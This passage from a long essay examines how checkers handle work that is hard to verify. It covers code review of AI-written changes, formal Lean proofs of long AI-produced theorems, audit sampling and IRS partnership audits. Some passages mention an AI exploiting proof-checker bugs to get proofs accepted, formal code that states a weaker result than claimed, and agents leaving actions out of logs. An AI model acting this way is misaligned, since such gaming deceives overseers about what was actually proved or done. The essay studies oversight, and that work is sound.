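Auditors also hide some of the hours they work. In 1999, the trainees' unrecorded or misallocated hours came to 5.4% of the hours they charged correctly, or about 11 hours for every 200. If a trainee spent those 11 hours on a difficult step after using up its five-hour budget, the firm's records would show five hours for a step that took 16. *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms*, which draws on interviews with partners and seniors, identifies six ways of manipulating time records. Records of checking time can therefore understate how long hard cases take, even when the checker finishes them.

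### Programmers who can't keep up

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August. The first author was an intern at Microsoft, where the other three work. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

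About 35% of the developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. While 47% said this had become more common since AI arrived, 19% said it had become less common. Another problem, changes being merged without a review they had wanted to give, occurred at least half the time for 15%, and the survey found no clear increase in it.

The interviews suggest that difficult changes have become harder to recognise. Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly from the author's record. One said that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's, because they can't tell how much the author was involved. In the survey, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often. When the author can't explain a change, the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning, so a change that looks quick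 to check may take much longer.

To cope, 57% had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, 41% more often assessed a change up front to decide whether to review it in depth, wait or skip it, and 40% sorted their queue more by importance or by where they could add the most value. No listed option covered putting off the changes that would take longest, so the survey can't show whether reviewers avoid changes because they are hard.

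AI review tools haven't made the workload feel manageable. Although 82% of respondents had used AI for review, no measure of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because heavy workloads led them to adopt it. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made reviewing faster. These answers can all be true if reviewing additional changes takes up the time saved. When the number of changes rises by 36%, as it did at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, each review has to take about 26% less time to keep total review time constant. After relying on AI, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

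Developers then chose the two most helpful measures from those they had used or seen. The most popular were having authors review their own work before submitting it (27%) and giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%). Blocking very large changes and assigning more people or hours each got 11%, but only 18% had seen size limits, while 31% had seen extra staffing. So roughly six in ten of those who had seen size limits chose them, compared with about a third for extra staffing. Size limits prevent some of the most demanding reviews, while extra staffing only adds capacity. The comparison is rough because developers who had seen few measures had few to choose from. A popular measure also may not catch more errors.

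### What reviewers say they do with AI-written changes

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Participants ranked eight review activities by time spent. Running the code ranked seventh for human-written changes (mean rank 5.98) and fifth for AI-written ones (4.91). Reading the description to understand the change's purpose fell from first to fourth. Rankings can't show whether reviews took longer overall, since one activity can move up only if another moves down.

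Another question asked what reviewers typically do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time, which is almost exactly what happens when a check reaches a time cap. For human-written changes, 19.4% said they would block approval until they had resolved the doubt, and 19.8% said they would approve the change and document the uncertainty. For AI-written changes, 43.9% said they would block approval and only 5.5% said they would approve.

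If reviewers behave this way, AI-written changes that are hard to review will more often wait in the queue than be approved without adequate review. But it is easier to be strict in a questionnaire than with a colleague waiting for approval. Several people who checked the web-browsing agent's work noticed a possible problem but didn't follow it up. Reviewers who skim a change also can't block it over flaws they miss.

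Some industry surveys are also sponsored by companies that could benefit from the results. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 people, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. That result could help CodeRabbit sell its product, but it may still be true, and it fits what the interviewees told Newman and colleagues. While 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understand the intent of such code without understanding every detail. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, so most of the others would have little idea what their reviewers miss.

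### More review that still falls short

The firms that Chen and Stratton studied put more labour into review after adopting coding agents, while developers say they review less thoroughly than they want to. Both can be true, because Chen and Stratton measured the effort reviewers spend, and the developers compared their own effort with what they thought a change needed. A reviewer who used to spend 25 minutes on a change that needed 30 may now spend 30 minutes on one that needs 45. The survey gives some reason to think AI has increased the effort needed, since 40% of developers said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often and 26% said less often.

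The two studies also differ in scope, since one averages over hundreds of firms and the other covers a single company, where experiences varied widely. Newman and colleagues chose most of their interviewees for their heavy review loads, and these people complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who didn't deal with their comments properly. In the survey, which sampled reviewers at random, more people reported a decrease in each problem since AI arrived than reported an increase. A company's average can therefore improve while the people who do the most reviewing fall further behind.

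## Case histories: checking long mathematical proofs

Programmers say they review less thoroughly than they want to, but we can't learn from a survey how long a thorough review would have taken. That time is easier to see in mathematics, where a proof is acceptable only if every step follows from what came before. Readers needed minutes to check one famous result of 2026 by that standard, while experts have disagreed since 2012 about whether another set of papers meets it.

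A journal ordinarily sends a paper to one or a few specialists, who read until they are satisfied and then recommend for or against publication. They rarely check every line. This works reasonably well for papers of a few dozen pages written in a style the specialists know.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid stack, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998, using ordinary mathematical argument and very large computer calculations. The full proof didn't appear until 2006. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) attributes the delay to the referees' difficulties in verifying a complex computer proof.

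The referees checked many specific claims in detail and found them essentially correct every time. This gave them "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right, but they didn't certify the whole proof, and it was published anyway. As in the debate examples, a sample of correct steps is weak evidence for an argument that a single wrong step could overturn.

In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check all of it. The team used proof assistants, programs in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language. A small core of code, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed list of logical rules. HOL Light, the assistant used for most of the project, has a kernel of a few hundred lines. The largest calculation finished in August 2014, more than eleven years after the announcement, and the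 final paper has 22 authors.

Some parts of the proof take a computer far longer to check than others. The main argument takes about five hours on one processor, and two of the three sets of calculations take less than a day each. The third set, which consists of hundreds of inequalities, takes about 5,000 hours, or 99% of the total. This caused little trouble because the team could divide the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and run them on 32 processor cores in under a week.

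During the project, the team corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one, none of which overturned the theorem. The referees had therefore been right about the approach. But the formal proof follows a reworked version of the argument, so Hales and colleagues don't claim the original text is free of errors.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers when two of them add up to the third. In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove it. They were long, used many terms that Mochizuki had invented, and relied on a vast body of his earlier work. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians that wants to write the argument in the proof assistant Lean, says that readers spent the first few years in seminars and workshops trying to understand the papers.

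In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki. They then reported a serious gap near the end of the argument, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. They thought no minor correction could fix it. Mochizuki replied that they had treated several objects as identical when the theory requires them to be distinct.

The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Publication normally ends the formal check, but critics thought the published version still had the same gap. Kirti Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) takes a third position, arguing that the proof compares many structures of a certain kind without clearly establishing that more than one exists.

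LANA began holding intensive working meetings in February 2025. A year later, its members had narrowed the dispute to whether two routes through one construction lead to the same result. LANA reached no verdict in its July 2026 report. Its members hadn't been able to reconstruct a proof of that point, and they didn't know whether the fault lay in the papers or in their own understanding. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) describes a separate effort to write the theory in Lean, partly to communicate it.

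Scholze and Stix pointed to a specific step, as a good debater should, so the difficulty here differs from that of an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can find the flaw. Eight years later, a neutral group still couldn't rule on the step, because judging it requires learning much of the theory behind it. Debate protocols that count judgements would count this as one.

Another proof may settle the conjecture first. On December 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it with Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), they had so far released only the statements in Lean, with a placeholder for each proof. Even the full proofs may not show whether Mochizuki's argument works.

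### Short and long proofs from AI

On July 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found using Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It says that if a certain determinant calculated from such a map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can reverse it.

A reader can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the map's Jacobian determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit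 Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), and a Lean version appeared on the day of the announcement.

Some AI proofs are very long. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day they produced a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, as OpenAI (October 2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

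In the same month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of short logical conditions. It said that for some c > 0, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's method needs a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

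which is eventually smaller than 2^(cn) for any positive c. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, though one that still refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow hadn't verified the proof personally but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Two other researchers soon posted proofs designed to be simpler.

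Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20, consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one person would need more than twelve years of full-time work to read them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean.)

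On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician's 940-page attempt at the same problem appeared. It had no formal version, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A reader can stop after finding one fatal error, but has to check the whole text to confirm that it contains none.

### Who pays for the check

An ordinary proof can leave out steps for each reader to fill in. A formal proof has to include every step, so the author, or the author's AI, does this work once. A reader then runs the kernel and reads the formal statement of the theorem and any definitions it uses. The time a person spends checking therefore depends on the length of the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

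| Result | Amount of material | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | One statement, already in Mathlib |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | One line, plus the library definitions it uses |
| Ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 | 249 pages | Twelve formal statements |
| Classification of finite simple groups | More than 250,000 lines of Lean behind the statement | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

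The last row shows that reading times still vary, but over a narrower range. Some theorems are hard even to state, and 5,600 lines of definitions could take an expert weeks to read carefully.

Running the kernel can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Needing a larger machine is a minor obstacle compared with years of expert reading, and the next person can rerun the check without learning the mathematics.

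The producer's effort can be large and hard to predict. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Buzzard gives a more extreme example from a theorem that Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalise. An eight-page part of the argument took the community six months, and the remaining part, which was under ten lines long, took more than a year.

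Some steps take a lot of work to check because they are too obvious for mathematicians to write out. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a short proof about randomised algorithms. Claude could formalise the clever probabilistic part fairly easily. The hard part was showing that a computer can combine several simple calculations in a reasonable time, which was so obvious that the blog's earlier account of the proof hadn't mentioned it.

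AI has greatly reduced these costs. Anthropic reports that Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and that the only Lean people wrote in that time was the one-line goal. Buzzard holds a five-year grant to do the same. OpenAI says each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000 to find, but Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many problems it spent that much on without success. Those failures may contain the tail of the cost distribution.

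Oversight is safer when the rare cases that take far longer than usual fall to the producer rather than the reader, because a reader who runs out of time may approve a proof anyway, while a producer who does so has no certificate to show. Accepting only certified work would exclude some good work, as would the earlier rule of rejecting unfinished checks. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, only about 45% came with any Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean because of a sign error.

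### Bad luck and hard problems

The time an automated search takes can vary enormously from run to run, even on the same problem. Gomes, Selman, Crato and Kautz (2000) studied this in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. Their programs solved puzzles by guessing a value, working out what followed, and going back when they reached a contradiction. When several guesses looked equally good, the programs picked one at random.

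The researchers ran the same program on the same puzzle many times, changing only the random choices. Many runs finished quickly, but a few took far longer, and the distribution of running times could have a tail so heavy that its mean was infinite. A bad early guess can commit the program to searching a huge set of possibilities that contains no solution.

They found that stopping a slow run and starting again with new random choices removes this tail. If the chance of a run lasting longer than t minutes without restarts is 1/√t for t ≥ 1, half the runs finish within four minutes, but 16% last more than 40 minutes, 3% last more than 1,000, and the mean is infinite.

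If the program instead restarts every four minutes, each attempt has a 50% chance of finishing. It will still be running after 40 minutes only if ten attempts in a row fail, which happens about one time in a thousand. The mean falls to six minutes. In general, if an attempt finishes before the limit with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows.

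Restarting works only if another attempt has a reasonable chance of being quick. If a problem takes ten hours whatever the program guesses, it will never finish under a four-minute limit. Unlucky guesses and hard problems can produce the same long tail in a log of many different problems, so the log alone isn't enough to tell whether restarts would help. Running one slow problem several more times is a better test, because the new times will vary widely if the first run was unlucky and will all be long if the problem is hard.

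The same test could work for people who check AI work. When a reviewer gets stuck, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's notes may choose a better starting point and finish quickly, so this is worth trying before anyone sets aside a week for the item. A second reviewer wouldn't have helped much with the abc papers, because many capable readers started afresh and got stuck at about the same place.

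Splitting a hard problem into pieces can shorten the time it takes to solve, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (Lipton, 2016) describes a computer proof, the longest at the time, that used this approach. Flyspeck's inequalities are also easy to split, but a dispute about one step of an unfamiliar theory is not.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

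A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Buzzard illustrates this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the definition, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition, although nobody could prove the statement.

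A mistake is more worrying if it makes the formal statement easier to prove than the intended theorem. Some formal proofs also cover only part of a paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, Buzzard found that the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume it did.

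Reading the statement is quick when its terms are already in Mathlib, which experts have checked. New definitions take more work to check. In November, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions. The best evidence that they were right was that an AI system had proved the theorem from them.

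Readers also have to trust the kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs in the kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to get past several programs. One of the new kernels has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent.

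Some people worried that an AI might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Hales and colleagues cite advice that an auditor of a formal proof should assume malicious intent. That advice is still sensible for AI-written proofs, since training may reward a model for getting a proof accepted.

### 700 Erdős problems without certificates

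Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems during his career, and a public website tracks which are still open. In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave its research agent, Aletheia, all 700 that the site then listed as open. Experts had to check its mathematics without formal proofs. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reported the results early the next year.

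The team couldn't have checked 700 answers by hand, so an AI verifier first reduced them to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then quickly narrowed these to 27 for experts to examine more closely. In the end, the team could give a definite grade to 200 answers.

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
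| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

In total, 63 answers, or 31.5%, were technically correct. These figures are for answers that passed one AI verifier in late 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and outside mathematicians confirmed the proof.

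The most useful result for the variance claim is that spotting mathematical mistakes took the experts less time than establishing whether an answer addressed the problem Erdős had meant and whether somebody had already published a solution. Some problems had become trivial because somebody left out a condition when copying them. Others used a term with two accepted meanings, and Aletheia chose the wrong one.

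In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed. A reviewer who saw only the answer could hardly have predicted that checking it would involve working out what Erdős had meant to ask.

Of the 13 meaningful answers, eight were already in the literature and five seemed to be new. The team had counted as many as nine as new before searching more thoroughly. In November 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* put the number at four. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification can't help with these difficulties. Requiring a Lean proof would have ruled out the 137 flawed answers, but all 50 answers to the wrong problem could still have passed.

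### Work without a formal statement

Parts of some computer programs can have certificates too. For example, a developer can state formally that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, and a proof checker can check a proof that the program always does this. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, a reviewer could read one statement instead of thousands of lines of code, and checking times for that kind of change would vary much less.

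Most of the work people give to AI has no formal statement to check it against. Nobody can formally specify what makes a legal analysis sound or a research plan sensible. Writing a specification also takes expert time, and if it runs to thousands of lines, the specification itself becomes hard to check. A team reviewing an ordinary pull request might prove that the program never shows one customer's data to another, but they would still have to ask whether the new feature is the one the customer wanted.

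A certificate also doesn't help the reader understand the result. The theorist Henry Yuen read an OpenAI paper in his field and found that it spent too long on routine preliminaries, then introduced the key idea deep in the text without drawing attention to it. The result had a Lean proof, but Yuen points out in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that this didn't give him any understanding. An overseer who has to decide what to do with a result, and not only whether it is true, still has to read the paper or ask for a clearer one.

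## Audit practice: how samples are drawn and what happens to items that cannot be checked

Without a formal statement to check work against, someone has to examine the work itself, and there is usually too much to check in full. Company auditors have long checked a sample instead. Their professional standards cover how to choose the items and what to do when one can't be checked, a problem that reviewers of AI work also face with hard cases.

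### Sampling by the dollar

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million, spread over thousands of invoices. The auditor wants to be 95% confident that less than $500,000 of this is wrong, a limit known as the tolerable misstatement. Choosing invoices at random would give a $200 invoice the same chance as a $2 million one. Monetary-unit sampling gives every dollar the same chance instead, so larger invoices come up more often. It works like this:

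1. Calculate the sample size. If the auditor expects no errors, it is 3.0 × $10,000,000 / $500,000 = 60. The factor 3.0 is −ln 0.05, rounded, where 0.05 is the accepted risk of wrongly passing the account.
2. Divide the $10 million by 60 to get the sampling interval, about $167,000.
3. Pick a random starting point within the first interval, such as the 40,000th dollar.
4. List the invoices with a running total. Take the invoice that contains the 40,000th dollar, then the one that contains the dollar one interval further on, and so on to the end.
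5. Check each selected invoice in full.

An invoice larger than the sampling interval contains at least one selected dollar, so the auditor always checks it. A $100,000 invoice has a 60% chance of selection, and a $1,000 invoice 0.6%.

If 5% of the dollars were wrong, 60 dollars chosen at random would all be right only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence that the error is below $500,000. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), applies the same numbers to safeguards in *AS 2315*. An auditor who tests 60 uses of a safeguard and finds no lapses may conclude that the lapse rate is probably below 5%.

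The auditor selects invoices by the amount at stake, regardless of how long each takes to check. Two $100,000 invoices each have a 60% chance of selection even if one takes ten minutes to check and the other takes a week. Checking time matters only in the earlier decision to use sampling, which the PCAOB justifies by weighing the time needed to examine everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion.

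This protects hard cases from neglect but makes the workload hard to predict. Suppose 5% of the money is in invoices that take ten hours each to check, while the rest take ten minutes each. A sample of 60 will contain three hard invoices on average and take about 40 hours. But it has roughly a one in twenty chance of containing none and taking ten hours, and a one in twelve chance of containing six or more and taking at least 69 hours.

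An auditor who could recognise the hard invoices beforehand could check fewer of them without biasing the result. In the standard formula for sampling from separate groups, the most precise estimate for a given number of hours comes from sampling each group at a rate proportional to

σ/√c,

where σ measures how much the errors vary within the group and c is the cost of one check. If σ is the same in both groups and a hard invoice costs sixty times as much to check, the auditor should sample hard invoices at about an eighth of the usual rate. Each one checked then counts for about eight times as much in the estimate. A high cost is therefore a reason to check fewer hard cases, but not to check none.

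The method samples only recorded items, so it can't reveal items that nobody recorded. To look for missing sales, the PCAOB suggests starting from the shipping documents. An overseer who samples from an AI agent's log would similarly miss any action the agent didn't log. The method also needs a dollar value for each item, and a pull request doesn't have one. The length of a pull request is a poor substitute, as the single-line change that would have broken a service's authentication shows.

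### When a selected item can't be checked

International Standard on Auditing 530 has separate rules for items that the check doesn't apply to and items that the auditor can't check. The UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), gives the example of an auditor who is checking that someone authorised each payment and selects a cancelled cheque. If the company cancelled it properly, there was no payment to authorise, so the auditor may replace it with another item.

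If the documents for an item are lost, the auditor must try another way to check it. Similarly, if a customer doesn't reply to a letter asking whether a debt is real, the auditor can check whether the customer later paid it. If no suitable alternative works, the auditor must treat the item as an error. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, uses the same wording.

The American rule, AS 2315, is more lenient than the international rule for checks on individual amounts. The auditor can leave items unchecked if the conclusion would stay the same even if all of them were wrong. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other procedures that would give enough evidence. The auditor should also ask why the items couldn't be checked, since missing documents may cast doubt on the managers' honesty. When testing safeguards, the auditor should ordinarily count an item that can't be checked as a lapse,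 much as under the international rule.

Both standards require the auditor to apply the planned check to every selected item. Their examples of items that can't be checked involve missing documents, and neither standard lists lack of time as a reason to skip the check.

Under the international rule, a single unchecked item can prevent a sample from supporting the conclusion the auditor wanted. If the auditor has to count one of the 60 selected dollars as wrong, the best estimate of the total error becomes one interval, or $167,000, and the 95% upper limit rises from $500,000 to about $790,000. An auditor who planned for one such failure would need a sample of about 95.

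This rule is like the earlier rule of rejecting unfinished checks, except that the auditor rejects a conclusion about the whole account instead of a single item. It also gives a hurried auditor a strong reason to hide the problem.

### Swapping hard items for easy ones

The easiest way to hide a troublesome invoice is to check an easier one instead, and many trainees in the 1999 Irish survey admitted doing this.

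Suppose the hard invoices again account for 5% of the $10 million, and that 80% of that money is wrong, along with 2% of the money in the other invoices. The total error is then $590,000, above the tolerable $500,000. The table shows the average results for a sample of 60.

| What the auditor does with hard invoices | Average estimate of the error | Chance of counting no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checks them | $590,000 | 2.6% |
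| Counts them all as wrong | $690,000 | 1.4% |
| Swaps them for easy ones | $200,000 | 30% |

Counting every hard invoice as wrong overstates the error by $100,000, while swapping them understates it by $390,000 and makes the auditor more than ten times as likely to pass an account that should fail. A bigger sample makes this worse, because an auditor who checked 600 dollars and still swapped every hard invoice would be more confident in the wrong estimate of around $200,000.

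A supervisor can detect swaps by comparing the invoices checked with the list of those selected, as long as the auditor can't alter the list. This would be easy to arrange for AI work, where software can choose the items, record the choice and flag any that the reviewer didn't finish.

### Tax audits of large partnerships

Tax authorities also choose which returns to check, but they don't have to give every dollar the same chance of being selected. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits few of the returns that take the most work to check.

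A partnership usually pays no income tax itself. Instead, its partners pay tax on their shares of its profits. A partner can be another partnership, so an auditor may have to trace income through many layers, and some structures loop back on themselves. *Tax Enforcement* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, covers partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners. The number of these with 20 or more layers rose from 36 in 2002 to more than 6,000 by 2019.

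The IRS audited 54 of the 20,052 large partnerships that filed returns for 2019, or 0.3%, down from 1.4% for 2007. Audits took an average of 345 staff hours over 614 days. IRS officials blamed the falling audit rate on budget cuts, which kept the agency from replacing staff who left. They also said that large partnership audits need specialists in partnership tax law and that some staff were still getting used to new audit procedures.

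About 81% of the partnership audits for 2010 to 2018 ended with no change to the return, more than twice the rate for large corporations. The GAO points out that an audit can end this way because the return was correct or because the auditors ran out of time before finding a problem, so the high rate doesn't show that the IRS was right to audit so few. The IRS generally has three years to make changes, and the average audit finished 1,090 days after the partnership filed, five days short of the limit. The IRS doesn't record how many audits it closed because time was running out, so its figures have the same problem as a review log in which an unfinished check looks complete.

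The IRS also has trouble learning which partnerships to audit. It uses statistical models to find risky returns, but it tested them on returns they had already flagged rather than on a random sample of all partnership returns. Officials said a random sample for one of the models would have cost too much. The models may therefore miss kinds of tax avoidance that the agency's experts don't already know about. The IRS has also completed so few audits that it has little data for testing the models' assumptions.

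### Letters with no audits behind them

A later report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, describes a case in which the IRS found suspicious returns but ran short of time. According to *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), the IRS wrote in October 2023 to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained unexplained discrepancies. It accepted 138 replies, rejected 182 and received no answer from the other 163.

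The IRS had warned that a missing or inadequate reply could lead to an audit, but in April 2024 it decided not to audit any of the 483 partnerships. Two reviewers were supposed to assess each reply at the same time, but the IRS was short of staff, so the second waited for the first to finish. The IRS also usually won't start an audit with less than a year left before the legal deadline. Of the partnerships that got a letter, 345 had failed to explain their figures and were not audited.

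The agency has also used an AI model to select 82 partnerships to audit from the 282,884 that had more than $10 million in assets in 2021. By the end of 2025, it had closed 36 of these audits, 92% of them with no change, and 43 were still in progress. TIGTA suggests the selection needs more work. However, the open audits may turn up more problems than the closed ones, since an audit that finds a problem probably takes longer.

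The IRS ran the model only once, to leave enough time for the audits. That excluded 2,204 returns filed after February 2023, so a partnership could avoid this check by filing late enough in the year. The IRS has agreed to run the model several times a year.

The IRS programme that covers partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year. For partnerships with at least $10 million in assets, a broader group than the GAO's, the audit rate fell from 2.7% for 2011 to less than 0.1% for 2023.

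### Cheaper audits by post

The earned income tax credit gives money to low-paid workers. The IRS mostly audits claims by mail before it pays the refund, and the GAO says these audits take less time than others. TRAC's *IRS Audits Poorest Families at Five Times the Rate for Everyone Else* reports that in fiscal 2021, the IRS audited 13.0 of every 1,000 low-income workers who claimed the credit and 2.6 of every 1,000 other individual taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service's *Audits of EITC Returns* notes that audit rates had fallen fastest for people with higher incomes over the previous decade.

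The two kinds of audit also have opposite defaults.

| | Large partnerships | Low-income credit claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | Examination of books and records | Letters |
| Share audited | 0.3% (tax year 2019) | 1.3% (fiscal 2021) |
| If the question is still open when time runs out | The return stands | The IRS charges the tax or keeps the refund |

According to the GAO, the source of the table's last entry, the IRS closes an audit when an individual doesn't answer its letters, and then collects the tax it recommended or withholds the refund. The claimant therefore has to prove that the claim is right, whereas with a partnership the IRS has to find a mistake in the return before the deadline. These defaults give the IRS less reason to look for errors in partnership returns, which also take far more of its time to prove.

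The IRS audited fewer Earned Income Tax Credit claims in fiscal 2024, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the IRS's examination and collection staff then fell from 27,217 at the end of that year to 17,517 in January 2026. New audits of individuals fell by 30% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and new audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27%, so the decline wasn't concentrated among high earners.

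The extra tax that the IRS proposed shows a shift towards cheaper audit methods. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports that the amount from field audits, in which auditors examine the taxpayer's records in person, fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025. The amount from audits by post rose to $7.7 billion in 2025.

### Which audits bring in more

Auditing easy returns might still be the best use of a small staff. The GAO found that audits of the lowest-income taxpayers produced more recommended tax per hour than audits of any other income group except the highest, so choosing them over audits of middle-income taxpayers makes sense if the aim is to raise money.

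*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and Stuart, 2023) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with about $5 for people with below-median incomes. These figures include the extra tax that people pay in later years after an audit. Audits of the rich cost more, but the additional revenue more than makes up for it. At those rates, moving $1 million of audit spending from the lower group to the higher one would raise about $7 million more.

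These estimates cover individuals, and the evidence on partnerships is less clear. TIGTA cites a 2024 study by Hess and colleagues that found the IRS recovered $20 for every dollar it spent auditing complex partnerships. The GAO found that audits of large partnerships that led to a change reduced the partnership's reported income by an average of $264,000. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the GAO's average doesn't capture the effect on the partners' own taxes and the two reports cover different groups of partnerships. But neither figure shows how much an additional partnership audit would bring in.

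The tax evidence supports the third link in the variance claim, that checkers under pressure skip hard cases, at least when the whole institution is short of staff. The second link, that hard cases are difficult to recognise, does not hold here, because the IRS can see from the return that a partnership is large. It is uncertain whether the skipped returns contain more than their share of the errors. Of the $539 billion in tax lost to underreporting, the IRS attributes $42 billion to income from partnerships and similar entities, but it warns that the partnership part may be too low because sophisticated tax avoidance is hard to detect in its audits.

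### Auditing what AI researchers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. They argue that a person's approval of AI-written work means little if the person doesn't understand it, so the audits would test that understanding by sampling. No company has tried them yet.

The item under audit is a contribution, meaning a meaningful piece of research such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It might include hundreds of pull requests. The audit would go as follows:

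1. Outside auditors with access to the company's code and records choose contributions within a fixed budget. They pick some because they are important or show signs of thin review, and others at random.
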